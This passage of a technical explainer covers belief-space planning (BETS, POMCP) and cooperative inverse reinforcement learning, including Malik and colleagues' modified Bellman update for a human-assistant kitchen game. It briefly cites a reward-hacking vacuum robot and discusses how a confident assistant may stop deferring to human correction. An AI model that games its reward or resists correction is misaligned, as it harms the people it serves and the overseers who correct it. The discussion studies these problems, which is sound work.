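| RockSample (15, 15) | 20.78 | 20.65 | 19.79 | 21.45 | 19.45 | 11.45 |
| RockSample (20, 20) | 14.97 | 13.91 | 11.30 | 10.77 | 0.28 | 4.33 |
| Light Dark (5) | 3.61 | 3.77 | 3.76 | 3.08 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| Light Dark (10) | 13.01 | 13.88 | 14.43 | 3.18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| PocMan, medium maze | 78.08 | 72.42 | 40.87 | – | 54.20 | 36.34 |
| PocMan, large maze | 78.95 | 77.47 | 69.87 | – | 60.49 | 39.91 |

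No planner did best on every problem. AdaOPS did best on the smaller RockSample, where it had good bounds. On the larger one, those bounds took too long to compute, so AdaOPS and DESPOT had to use a crude upper bound and POMCPOW had to use random rollouts. Their low scores there show how much they depend on good bounds and informed rollouts. BetaZero did best on Light Dark (10), where the hidden state is a single number and a mean and standard deviation describe the belief well.

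BETS had its clearest lead in PocMan, where a ghost might be in any of several corridors, and the direction it moves depends on the corridor. To test whether the embeddings were responsible, Solinas and colleagues trained value networks on the same PocMan episodes, using a different description of the belief for each. The networks predicted returns more accurately from the embeddings than from the means and variances of a filter with 8,192 particles, 16 times as many as BETS used, so more particles alone would not have closed the gap.

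The setup of the comparison favours BETS in some respects. BETS's developers ran the comparison, and they tuned BETS's training on every problem but BetaZero's only on PocMan. They gave all the planners the same numbers of simulations and particles, not the same amount of time. In RockSample, this left BetaZero with 256 particles at test time after training with 1,000. Each BETS simulation takes a lot of computation because it runs several neural networks. In the large maze, 100 simulations took 2.3 seconds per move on a graphics card. BETS also had to be trained on each problem beforehand, while DESPOT, AdaOPS and POMCPOW need no such training.

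After training, the policy network alone provided much of the benefit of the search. It took less than 25 milliseconds per move and still beat every rival planner on the larger RockSample and in both mazes. In Light Dark (10), it did better than the full search. Solinas and colleagues suggest that continuous observations keep the tree shallow there, so a single search depends on a few noisy value estimates, while the policy network has averaged over many searches.

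## Why is learning a person's goal a partially observable problem?

People often struggle to say exactly what they want, and a machine that optimises a badly stated objective may do something nobody wanted. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that before building a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we should be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. A textbook example is a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded whenever it cleans up dirt. Its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

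Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the value alignment problem. They propose giving the assistant the same reward function as the person but hiding its parameters. The assistant knows its job is to get the person what they want, but it has to find out what that is. The person's goal is therefore a hidden part of the state, like the location of the tiger.

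### The CIRL game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and an assistant. It consists of:

- a set X of visible world states x
- a set of actions for each player, A_H for the human and A_R for the assistant
- transition probabilities T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R), which depend on both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ
- a reward function R(x, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- a distribution P₀(x₀, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameter
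- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random draw of x₀ and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the world state and choose their actions, and then each sees what the other did. The human's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the assistant's can depend only on what has happened. The assistant doesn't observe the rewards as they arrive, because they could give θ away. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

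Σₜ γᵗ R(xₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ).

The reward parameter stays the same for the whole game. A newer version of the game, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), lets the human's preferences change from round to round, as long as the sequence of changes is fixed in advance. If an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier play, fundamental limits apply to how well any assistant can learn to help.

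### Reasons to watch, ask, wait and accept correction

An assistant that is certain of its objective can't learn anything more about it from the human. In a CIRL game, the human's actions carry information about θ, so the assistant has a reason to watch them. It may also have a reason to ask questions, as the agent in Tiger has a reason to listen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for learning or teaching, because both players already gain when the assistant understands the goal.

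Waiting can be worthwhile when an assistant is uncertain about a person's goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a game in which the assistant learns the true reward function after a delay. Until then, the best policy balances the reward the assistant expects to earn now against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals later, so it tends to avoid actions that would rule out some of those goals.

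Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that uncertainty can also make it worthwhile to accept correction. Suppose an assistant is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth +2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the action and the human always decides correctly, the average rises to +6. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, the average is 6 − 10e, so proposing the action is still better than acting without asking as long as e is below 0.4.

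This incentive weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so deferring is better only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time.

The assistant may also become confident in the wrong goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. If the prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability. The assistant might then become certain of the wrong goal that best fits the evidence and have no reason to defer to the person.

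### How this differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older method from which CIRL takes its name, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. Giving a robot that reward function as its own would not achieve value alignment, because a robot that had watched someone make coffee every morning would then try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's objective is always to satisfy the human, so it learns to make coffee for the person who wants it.

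IRL also treats the robot as a passive observer of someone who behaves as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher might explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, and a good student might ask what a button does, but standard IRL doesn't model either behavior.

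A small example shows that an expert demonstration may not be the best one. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess for θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth 1.00, and a robot that expects expert behaviour concludes she values the two equally. It makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

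The human does best by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, although teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ.

The difference was much larger in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator first steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were more rewarding than others, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. Expert demonstrators went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. Teaching demonstrators also visited other rewarding areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the robot's regret, the reward it lost by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. Teaching reduced regret from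 11.3 to 0.2 with three reward features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. The demonstrators were programs that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment doesn't test whether people teach this way.

IRL can be seen as a special case of CIRL. If the human demonstrates first and ignores the robot, the robot's best response is to infer θ by IRL and then act as if θ were the mean of its belief. CIRL also lets the human choose her actions with the robot's inferences in mind.

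### The kitchen game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses a cooking game to study CIRL. A human and an assistant prepare a meal together, and only the human knows the recipe. At each step, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or waits. Both earn a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. The visible state is the amount of each ingredient prepared so far, and the reward parameter θ is the recipe. All recipes are equally likely at the start, and the human can't directly tell the assistant which one she wants.

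In the basic version there are two recipes:

| Recipe | Bread | Meat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tomato soup | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both recipes need meat, so the assistant can safely add it in the first round if the human adds something else. Suppose they have agreed that she will add bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. If the assistant sees bread, it adds the second unit of bread while she waits. If it sees tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes while she adds bread. They finish either meal in two rounds.

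This game is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a problem in which several decision-makers share a reward but have different information. It isn't an ordinary POMDP because the human can't be treated as part of the environment. Her best action depends on what the assistant will conclude from it, and what the assistant should conclude depends on how she chooses her actions.

In general, Dec-POMDPs are harder than POMDPs. Each player may have private observations and must consider what the others have seen, what they believe about everyone else's observations, and so on. Finding the best policies is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. A CIRL game is easier because θ is the only private information, and the human learns it before the first move.

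### Replacing two players with a coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn a CIRL game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, adapting a 2013 result by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players can see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a decision rule δ for the human. The decision rule is a table that assigns a human action to every possible value of θ. The human takes the action the table lists for her own θ. Her action is the coordinator's observation.

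In the first round of the kitchen game, the coordinator might choose meat for the assistant and this rule for the human: "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup". The hidden state is the recipe. If the human adds bread, the coordinator can rule out soup. In general, the belief update is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a_H, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise,

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. (If the world's response to an action depends on chance, this doesn't affect the update, because T doesn't depend on θ.) With three ingredients and two recipes there are 16 possible rules. Twelve of them give different actions for the two recipes and reveal the answer immediately, though some of these waste an ingredient. The other four reveal nothing.

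The reduction does not lose any good policies, because the coordinator can exactly reproduce the behavior of any pair of policies for the two players. After any history h, it chooses the next action the assistant's policy would take and writes a table of what the human would do for each θ.

Conversely, the two players can follow any coordinator policy without a real coordinator during the game. The coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can work out privately what it would choose. The assistant then takes its assigned action, and the human looks up the action assigned to her θ. The best coordinator policy therefore has exactly the same value as the best pair of policies.

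The new POMDP has |X| · |Θ| states, one for each combination of visible world state and reward parameter θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history, which grows at every step. It also follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state, the assistant's belief about θ and, for the human, θ itself.

Solving this POMDP finds an optimal plan for players who can agree on one before the human sees θ, but several plans may be equally good. In the kitchen game, the human could also wait if she wants a sandwich and add tomatoes if she wants soup, and the players would still finish in two rounds. If she followed this plan while the assistant expected the earlier one, the assistant would assign her waiting a probability of zero under both recipes and couldn't use Bayes' rule to update its belief. Hadfield-Menell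 and colleagues acknowledge that designers can't program people to follow the computed plan.

### The cost of decision rules

The reduction keeps the number of states manageable, but it creates a very large number of actions. For each of the |Θ| reward parameters, a decision rule can list any of the |A_H| human actions, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator can combine each with any of the assistant's actions, for a total of

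|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|.

With three ingredients, each player has four actions, because waiting is also an option. With two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 actions. (Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives 32, but its own formula gives 64.)

| Ingredients | Recipes | Assistant's actions | Coordinator's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 343 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 16,807 |
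| 6 | 10 | 7 | about 2 billion |

Exact value iteration has too many plans to consider almost immediately. With three ingredients and two recipes, there are four possible observations, so an agent with four actions has 4⁵ = 1,024 two-step plans before pruning, and the coordinator has 64⁵, or more than a billion.

A large number of actions can be harder for POMCP to handle than a large number of states. POMCP samples states, and it found good plans in games as large as PocMan, which has 10⁵⁶ states, compared with about 10¹⁰ in Malik and colleagues' largest kitchen. But it has to compare actions, and UCB1 tries every action at a node once before it repeats any.

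With 16,807 actions at the root, a search with 30,000 simulations could try most actions only once or twice, so their averages would depend almost entirely on luck. With seven actions, the same search could try each one more than 4,000 times. With 16,807 actions, trying every possible second action after every first one would take at least 16,807², or about 280 million, simulations, even if the human always responded in the same way.

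POMCP repeats much of this work. In a simulation where the human wants soup, only the soup entry in her table affects what she does. With six ingredients and four recipes, 343 decision rules have the same soup entry, but POMCP credits the result to only one of them. It can't credit all 343 equally, because the other entries determine what the assistant should conclude from her action.

### Holding the human model fixed

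A designer can avoid decision rules by specifying in advance how the human behaves. The human model π_H(a_H | x, θ) gives the probability of each human action in each visible state for each possible goal. The human then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant is the only decision-maker. Hadfield-Menell calls the result an assistance POMDP, and Rohin Shah and colleagues developed a similar formulation in 2020. Its state is s = (x, θ), its actions are the assistant's own, and the human's actions are observations. Its transition probabilities are

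P(x′, θ | x, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | x, θ) T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R),

where the sum is over the human's actions and θ never changes. In the basic kitchen game, the assistant has four actions instead of 64. *AssistanceZero* (2025) calls a policy that solves this problem a best response to the human model.

The idea predates CIRL. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined a hidden-goal MDP, in which a person picks a goal at the start and an assistant sees everything except that goal. The person follows a fixed policy that "need not be optimal in any sense". The two take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing if it has no useful help to offer. In one application, a user looks for a folder on a computer and the assistant offers shortcuts.

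Finding the best policy for an assistant can be hard even when the human's policy is fixed. Fern and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, like the general POMDP problem. This holds even if every action has a predictable effect on the world, because the human's choices can still be random, and this randomness can simulate any other kind. However, the proof relies on a human whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to help.

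Helping can be much easier if the person's actions are informative. In a more restricted model, the assistant offers to carry out the person's next action, and the person accepts whenever the offer suits their goal. A simple strategy is to offer the action most likely to be accepted. If the person refuses and does something else, the assistant can rule out every goal that the offer would have suited. The remaining goals all suit the action the person took, which was no more likely to be acceptable than the offer, so together they had at most half of the previous probability. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the person therefore refuses at most ten offers before the assistant knows the goal. More generally, Fern and colleagues show that the expected loss compared with an assistant that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of the initial uncertainty.

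A fixed human model also changes what the assistant learns from each action. The belief update is now

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(a_H | x, θ).

Suppose the human in the kitchen game ignores the assistant and chooses at random among the ingredients she needs. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread half the time, and if she wants soup, she does so a third of the time. When the assistant sees her add bread, its belief that she wants a sandwich rises from 0.5 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. Under the agreed plan, the same action would have raised it to 1. What the assistant learns from an action therefore depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

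The weaker evidence can lead to failure. Suppose the assistant added meat in the first round while the human added bread. Only one round is left, and any surplus ingredient spoils the meal. A human who wants a sandwich will add bread, and one who wants soup will add tomatoes. The assistant can wait, which completes the sandwich, or add tomatoes, which completes the soup. Its best choice is to wait, which succeeds with probability 0.6. Under the agreed plan, the assistant would know that the human wanted a sandwich and would succeed every time.

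A designer could include teaching in a fixed model of the human by writing a rule such as "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" into π_H. The assistant would then interpret her choice of ingredient correctly. But the planner can't discover such a rule itself, and the modelled human can't change her behaviour when the assistant changes its plan. The coordinator's solution includes the best way to teach, but it assumes that the human will calculate her part perfectly and follow the same plan as the assistant.

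An assistance POMDP assumes that its human model is accurate, but it can use any model, including one learned from data, so it doesn't have to assume that people are rational. The designer can relax the accuracy assumption a little by making parts of the model hidden as well. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant has to infer the person's reward parameters and biases together. This takes more inference but doesn't give the assistant any more actions to choose from.

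Malik and colleagues kept the smaller set of actions without fixing the human's behaviour in advance. Their method calculates her response to the assistant's plan during the search.

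## How does tree search plan around a human partner?

The simplest way to plan an assistant's actions with POMCP is to put a fixed model of the human inside the simulator. The model picks the human's action, the simulator returns it as part of the observation, and POMCP needs no changes.

### A fixed human in the simulator

Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *POMCoP*, applied belief-based planning to sidekicks, the computer-controlled partners of human players in cooperative video games. Macindoe (2013), in *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems*, describes the simulator in detail. In his game Cops and Robbers, the player and the sidekick catch a robber by both standing on its square. There are several robbers, and the sidekick doesn't know which one the player is after. Robbers run from the sidekick, so it can drive one towards the player, but one-way doors make it costly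 to chase the wrong one. In one version, a simulated turn works as follows:

1. The game applies the sidekick's action.
2. The modelled player keeps her target or, with probability 0.1, switches to another.
3. She usually takes the shortest route to her target, but one time in ten she moves at random.
4. The game applies her move and returns the visible board as the observation.

Macindoe compares the modelled human to a player who announces her strategy in advance and gives up the right to change it. The sidekick looks for the best response to that strategy rather than the best pair of strategies. The modelled player need not be competent. In Macindoe's treasure hunt, she forgot which places she and the sidekick had already searched.

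The sidekick in Cops and Robbers can also ask the player for her target, and the search evaluates this question like any other action. A simpler sidekick in the same thesis looked only one step ahead and assumed it would follow a fixed policy afterwards. On one map it asked the same question forever. The player had to answer instead of moving, so the board didn't change and the sidekick had the same reason to ask again. The POMCP sidekick plans beyond the answer, and on four of the five small maps it asked early and then acted on what it learned.

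Macindoe's rollouts favoured moves towards the sampled player's target, which a real sidekick wouldn't know. This can make the estimated values of new nodes too high, as can rollouts in Tiger that use the tiger's location. Choices inside the tree still depend only on the history, so further simulations can correct the error.

### When the true goal disappears from the particles

A person's goal θ is especially easy to lose from POMCP's particles because it never changes. If the particles lose a moving object's position, a nearby particle may later move there, but the simulator copies θ unchanged from one state to the next, so it cannot restore a lost goal. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) notes that the number of distinct values of a fixed parameter can only fall, often to a handful or even one. *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space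 Markov models* (2013) adds that standard filters that treat such a parameter as part of the state are not guaranteed to converge.

One surprising action may be enough to eliminate the true goal from the planner's particles. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals and 1,000 particles. The human makes a slip with a probability of 1% under her true goal and 50% under each of the others. The correct belief in her true goal falls from 10% to 0.22%. If the planner then draws 1,000 new particles, there is an 11% chance that none of them carries that goal. An exact belief would recover to 85% after two more actions that were each 50 times as likely under the true goal as under the others, but a particle set that had lost the goal would never recover.

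The true goal can disappear from the particles even when there is no evidence against it. Suppose two goals start with 50 particles each and the human's actions reveal nothing about which is correct. Every update draws 100 new particles at random from the old ones, so the split changes by chance. The probability that two randomly drawn particles carry different goals falls by 1% per update on average, and halves after about 69 updates. Eventually all the particles carry the same goal, which is the wrong one half the time.

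With a short list of goals, the planner can avoid all this by storing one probability per goal and applying Bayes' rule after each human action. If the world state x is fully visible, only θ is hidden, so an update takes one multiplication per goal. The search then draws θ from this exact belief, as in PO-UCT. This method needs a human model that can return action probabilities, not just sampled actions.

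In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an observer chooses actions that help it work out what someone else is trying to do. Its search also updates the belief inside the tree, at each chance node, before sampling a goal, the next states and an observation. This takes more computation per simulated step than sampling only at the root.

Other repairs keep the particles but let their goals change. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013) describes "artificial dynamics", which adds random changes to a parameter that is really constant, and warns that this can bias the estimates. Macindoe's modelled player, who switches targets with probability 0.1 per turn, has the same effect. After ten turns, the planner gives her only a 35% chance of never having switched, so old evidence about her target counts for less. On one map, this assumption contributed to a bad decision to go through a one-way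 door in pursuit of the wrong robber, because the planner's model allowed the player to switch to that robber later.

A planner can also redraw each particle's parameter from the parameter's distribution given the particle's stored history. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* explains that this reduces but does not eliminate the loss of variety, because the stored histories are themselves samples. In an assistance game with a visible world, the history is known exactly, so redrawing θ is the same as sampling from the exact belief.

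### How the human's response replaces decision rules

A fixed human model doesn't account for how the human's behaviour changes when the assistant changes its plan. The coordinator described in the previous section accounts for this, but it has to choose among |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules. Malik and colleagues showed how to calculate the best rule instead of searching for it.

Their method starts from a complete conditional plan σ for the assistant. The plan consists of a first action a_R and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take. Exact value iteration works backwards from the horizon, so it already has an alpha-vector for every follow-up plan. The assistant can only average the entries of such a vector over its belief, because it doesn't know θ. The human does know θ, so her value for each action depends only on the entries for her own goal:

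Q_H(x, θ, a_H, σ) = Σ T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) α_v(a_H)(x′, θ),

where the sum is over x′ and α_v(a_H) is the alpha-vector of the follow-up to a_H. (If the world is random, the follow-up should depend on x′ as well.) A rational human takes the action with the highest value, so the new plan's alpha-vector is

α_σ(x, θ) = R(x, θ) + γ max Q_H(x, θ, a_H, σ),

where the maximum is over a_H. Malik and colleagues call this the modified Bellman update. Its only new element is the maximum, which stands where an ordinary backup would average over observations.

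No decision rule appears, because the best rule can be assembled one entry at a time. Once σ is fixed, what a human who wants soup does has no effect on the reward of one who wants a sandwich. For any decision rule δ, the expected future value is a sum over goals, and each term contains only one entry of δ. Therefore

max over δ of Σ b(θ) Q_H(x, θ, δ(θ), σ) = Σ b(θ) max Q_H(x, θ, a_H, σ),

with both sums over θ and the right-hand maximum over a_H. With seven human actions and ten recipes, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, decision rules, but only 70 values to compare.

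Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update still finds an optimal policy. They argue that the maximum always selects the human's best action for her goal, so a backup never discards the best plan. They also prove that the update reduces the time and memory for one step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. The savings compound over several steps. In the two-recipe kitchen, the factor for one step is 16, but the number of unpruned two-step plans falls from 64⁵ to 4⁵, a factor of about a million.

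The remaining growth comes from the human's actions, which are the assistant's observations. A backup still produces |A_R| · |Γ|^|A_H| plans before pruning. A new recipe adds entries to each alpha-vector, while a new ingredient adds another branch to every plan.

### Signalling in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues use the two-recipe kitchen to show how the joint solution changes the human's behaviour. The assistant begins by adding meat. In their baseline, the human chooses as if she were cooking alone, picking at random between meat and bread for a sandwich, or among all three ingredients for soup. If she adds bread, the assistant's belief in a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. In the joint solution, she waits if she wants a sandwich and adds tomatoes if she wants soup, so the assistant learns which dish she wants from her first move. Waiting would waste a turn if she were alone, and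 Malik and colleagues describe it as pure signalling.

The baseline options don't fit the recipes very well. Each recipe needs exactly one unit of meat, which the assistant has just added, so a human who added more meat would spoil either meal. If she ignored the assistant, she would add meat half the time for a sandwich and a third of the time for soup. Opening with meat would then succeed at most 42% of the time, while opening with bread and then waiting would guarantee every sandwich, a 50% success rate. If she notices the meat, she has to add bread for a sandwich and can add bread or tomatoes for soup. Seeing bread then raises the belief in a sandwich to 2/3, not 0.6.

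The assistant doesn't need the signal in this game. After the human waits, a sandwich needs two units of bread, one from each player. After she adds tomatoes, soup still needs one unit of bread and one of tomatoes. The assistant can add bread in both cases and leave the rest to her. The joint solution succeeds because she plans around the assistant, even if the assistant learns nothing from the signal.

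A third recipe makes the signal necessary. Suppose she might also want a sauce of one unit of meat and three of tomatoes. The assistant can add meat first, but its second ingredient can't be the same for all three recipes, since bread would spoil the sauce and tomatoes would spoil the sandwich. Consider the plan "add meat; then add tomatoes if she adds tomatoes, and bread if she adds bread or waits". Without discounting, her first move has these values if she plays the last round well:

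| What she wants | Add bread | Add tomatoes | Wait | Entry in the alpha-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sauce | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding more meat is worth 0 in every row. The solver takes the highest value in each row and finds that the plan always succeeds. Enumeration would have required checking this plan against 4³ = 64 decision rules.

The soup row shows pedagogic behaviour. Soup needs both bread and tomatoes, so someone cooking alone could start equally well with either. But the assistant would take bread to mean a sandwich and add more bread, so a human who wants soup has to start with tomatoes. If she instead watched each of the assistant's moves and then picked at random among the ingredients still missing, the team would succeed only five times in six. She would want soup a third of the time and start with bread in half of those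 cases, and the assistant would then wrongly guess that she wanted a sandwich.

Her signal can be useful without fully identifying the recipe. After she adds tomatoes, the assistant doesn't know whether she wants soup or sauce, but adding more tomatoes works for either, and she can add the last ingredient herself.

### Humans who sometimes choose badly

The modified update also works for a human who is not perfectly rational, as long as her choices depend on her action values. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over the actions she might take:

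α_σ(x, θ) = R(x, θ) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(x, θ, a_H, σ),

where the sum is over a_H. A Boltzmann-rational human has π_H(a_H | Q_H) ∝ exp(β Q_H). Suppose she wants soup in the example above, where one action is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0. With β = 5 she adds tomatoes 98% of the time, and with β = 1 only 48% of the time. The same β describes a more careful person when the rewards are larger, because only the product of β and the values matters.

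According to Malik and colleagues, an earlier method that Fisac and others published in 2017 also allowed for a Boltzmann-rational human, but it computed values on a grid of beliefs and did not guarantee an optimal solution. The modified update works with any model in which the values of the human's actions determine their probabilities, such as one in which the human usually takes the best action and occasionally picks one at random.

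The proof of optimality covers only the rational form and may not extend to the Boltzmann-rational one. A Boltzmann-rational human makes a mistake more often when it does less harm. Suppose she has a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, with β = 5, so her expected value is 0.993. If the assistant learns to recover from the mistake well enough to make the bad action worth 0.2, she chooses it more often and her expected value falls to 0.986. The assistant's best plan may therefore be to respond badly to mistakes on purpose.

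Ordinary pruning could discard such a plan, because responding badly is never the best choice once the mistake has happened. An assistant that replans after each move wouldn't carry out the plan, for the same reason. Malik and colleagues don't discuss this problem. It can't arise with a rational human, because a better follow-up never lowers her highest action value.

### A point-based version

Malik and colleagues apply the same idea to PBVI. For each belief in its set, the solver calculates how the human would respond to a candidate plan and uses her response in the backup. They prove the same error bound as for ordinary PBVI. Because the human's behaviour changes from one backup to the next, they construct a separate POMDP for each backup in the proof. They add the next step's alpha-vectors to the state, which fixes her response, and then apply the original argument.

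The paper's backup formula can count the human's reward twice. Like ordinary PBVI, it picks the best follow-up to each observation separately, and here the observations are the human's actions. But whether she adds bread depends on how the assistant would respond to bread, to tomatoes and to waiting. If the solver picks these follow-ups separately, one term may treat a human who wants soup as adding bread while another treats her as adding tomatoes, and both terms count her reward. A consistent backup has to compare whole sets of follow-ups, and there are up to |Γ|^|A_H| of these for each assistant action. The error bound assumes a correct backup, so it would not cover the error from choosing separately.

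### Adapted POMCP, line by line

Tree search has no alpha-vectors from which to read the human's values, so the adapted version of POMCP estimates them as it goes. The tree alternates between assistant actions and human actions. For each assistant action it stores one average, as before. For each human action that might follow, it stores a separate average V_θ for every reward parameter. The outer loop is unchanged. With the bookkeeping written out in full, a simulation is:

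```
SIMULATE(s = (x, θ), h, depth)
 1  if γ^depth < ε: return 0
 2  if h is not in the tree: add it and return ROLLOUT(s, h, depth)
 3  choose the a_R that maximises V(ha_R) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha_R))
 4  for every human action a_H:
 5      U(a_H) ← V_θ(ha_R a_H) + c √(log N_θ(ha_R) / N_θ(ha_R a_H))
 6  draw a_H from the human model π_H applied to the scores U
 7  draw x′ from T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) and let s′ = (x′, θ)
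 8  R ← r(s) + γ · SIMULATE(s′, ha_R a_H, depth + 1)
 9  add s to B(h)
10  add 1 to N(h), N(ha_R), N_θ(ha_R) and N_θ(ha_R a_H)
11  V(ha_R) ← V(ha_R) + (R − V(ha_R)) / N(ha_R)
12  V_θ(ha_R a_H) ← V_θ(ha_R a_H) + (R − V_θ(ha_R a_H)) / N_θ(ha_R a_H)
13  return R
```

Lines 1 to 3 work as in ordinary POMCP, with rollouts that pick both players' actions at random.

Lines 4 to 6 simulate the human. Unlike the assistant, she knows θ, so she can use the averages for her own goal. Line 5 adds the usual exploration bonus to each average to give a score. In line 6, a rational human takes the action with the highest score, while a Boltzmann-rational human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βU). Either one first tries any actions that no simulation has tried for that goal.

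Line 7 leaves θ unchanged, and line 8 continues the simulation from the history that now includes both players' actions. Lines 9 and 10 store the particle and update the counts. Line 11 then uses the return R to update the assistant's average, which mixes all goals in proportion to the belief. Line 12 uses R to update the human's average for the sampled goal only. A simulation in which she wants soup therefore improves the estimate of what she should do when she wants soup and doesn't change the estimates for her other goals.

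With six ingredients and four recipes, the tree stores a table of 7 × 4 = 28 values below each assistant action, one for each human action and recipe, instead of 2,401 decision rules. The assistant chooses among seven actions instead of 16,807. Malik and colleagues expect the same change to work in SARSOP, DESPOT and other solvers.

The table fills unevenly because each simulation draws its goal from the belief. If a goal has a probability of 1%, about 300 of 30,000 simulations at the root will use it, or about six for each of the 49 pairs of actions if they are divided evenly. After so few tries, the simulated human with that goal will still act largely at random. This matters because the correct interpretation of an action depends on what people with every other goal would do. Drawing unlikely goals more often would help the simulated human learn, but the assistant's averages would need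 weights to correct for the extra draws.

### Does the search converge to the best plan?

Malik and colleagues state a theorem that adapted POMCP, with suitable exploration, has the same convergence guarantee that Silver and Veness gave for PO-UCT. Exploration makes the search try every human action infinitely often, so its estimates of those actions' values converge to the true values. Once the values are correct, the human's behaviour is fixed, so the game becomes an ordinary POMDP and Silver and Veness's theorem applies.

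One weakness comes from the earlier theorem, which rests on the flawed analysis of UCT's logarithmic bonus. Two others are specific to this algorithm, and Malik and colleagues do not discuss them. The examples below are not from their paper.

The human's policy changes during the search, so early simulations reflect a policy she no longer follows. Suppose the search in the three-recipe kitchen runs 1,000 simulations per recipe through "add meat". In the first 100 for each recipe, the human picks evenly among her four actions. After that, she adds bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup or sauce. The node for "bread" then holds 925 particles for a sandwich and 25 for each of the other recipes. The assistant therefore assigns a 95% probability to a sandwich, although the human's current policy implies 100%. With ten times as many simulations, the assistant would assign 99.5%.

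In ordinary POMCP, the particles at a node always come from the right distribution, even if the search has chosen its actions badly. With a human partner, they do so only in the limit, and only if the human's policy converges. After the real human acts, the planner can reduce the error by discarding the particles and applying Bayes' rule with the final values in the human's table. But this does not correct the averages that the search used to choose the assistant's action.

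More simulations may reduce the early errors, but the two players can also settle on a poor convention. Each player's best actions depend on the other's, so the "true" values in the proof hold only for some assistant plan. If that plan is not the best one, the estimated values of the human's actions can converge without leading to the optimum.

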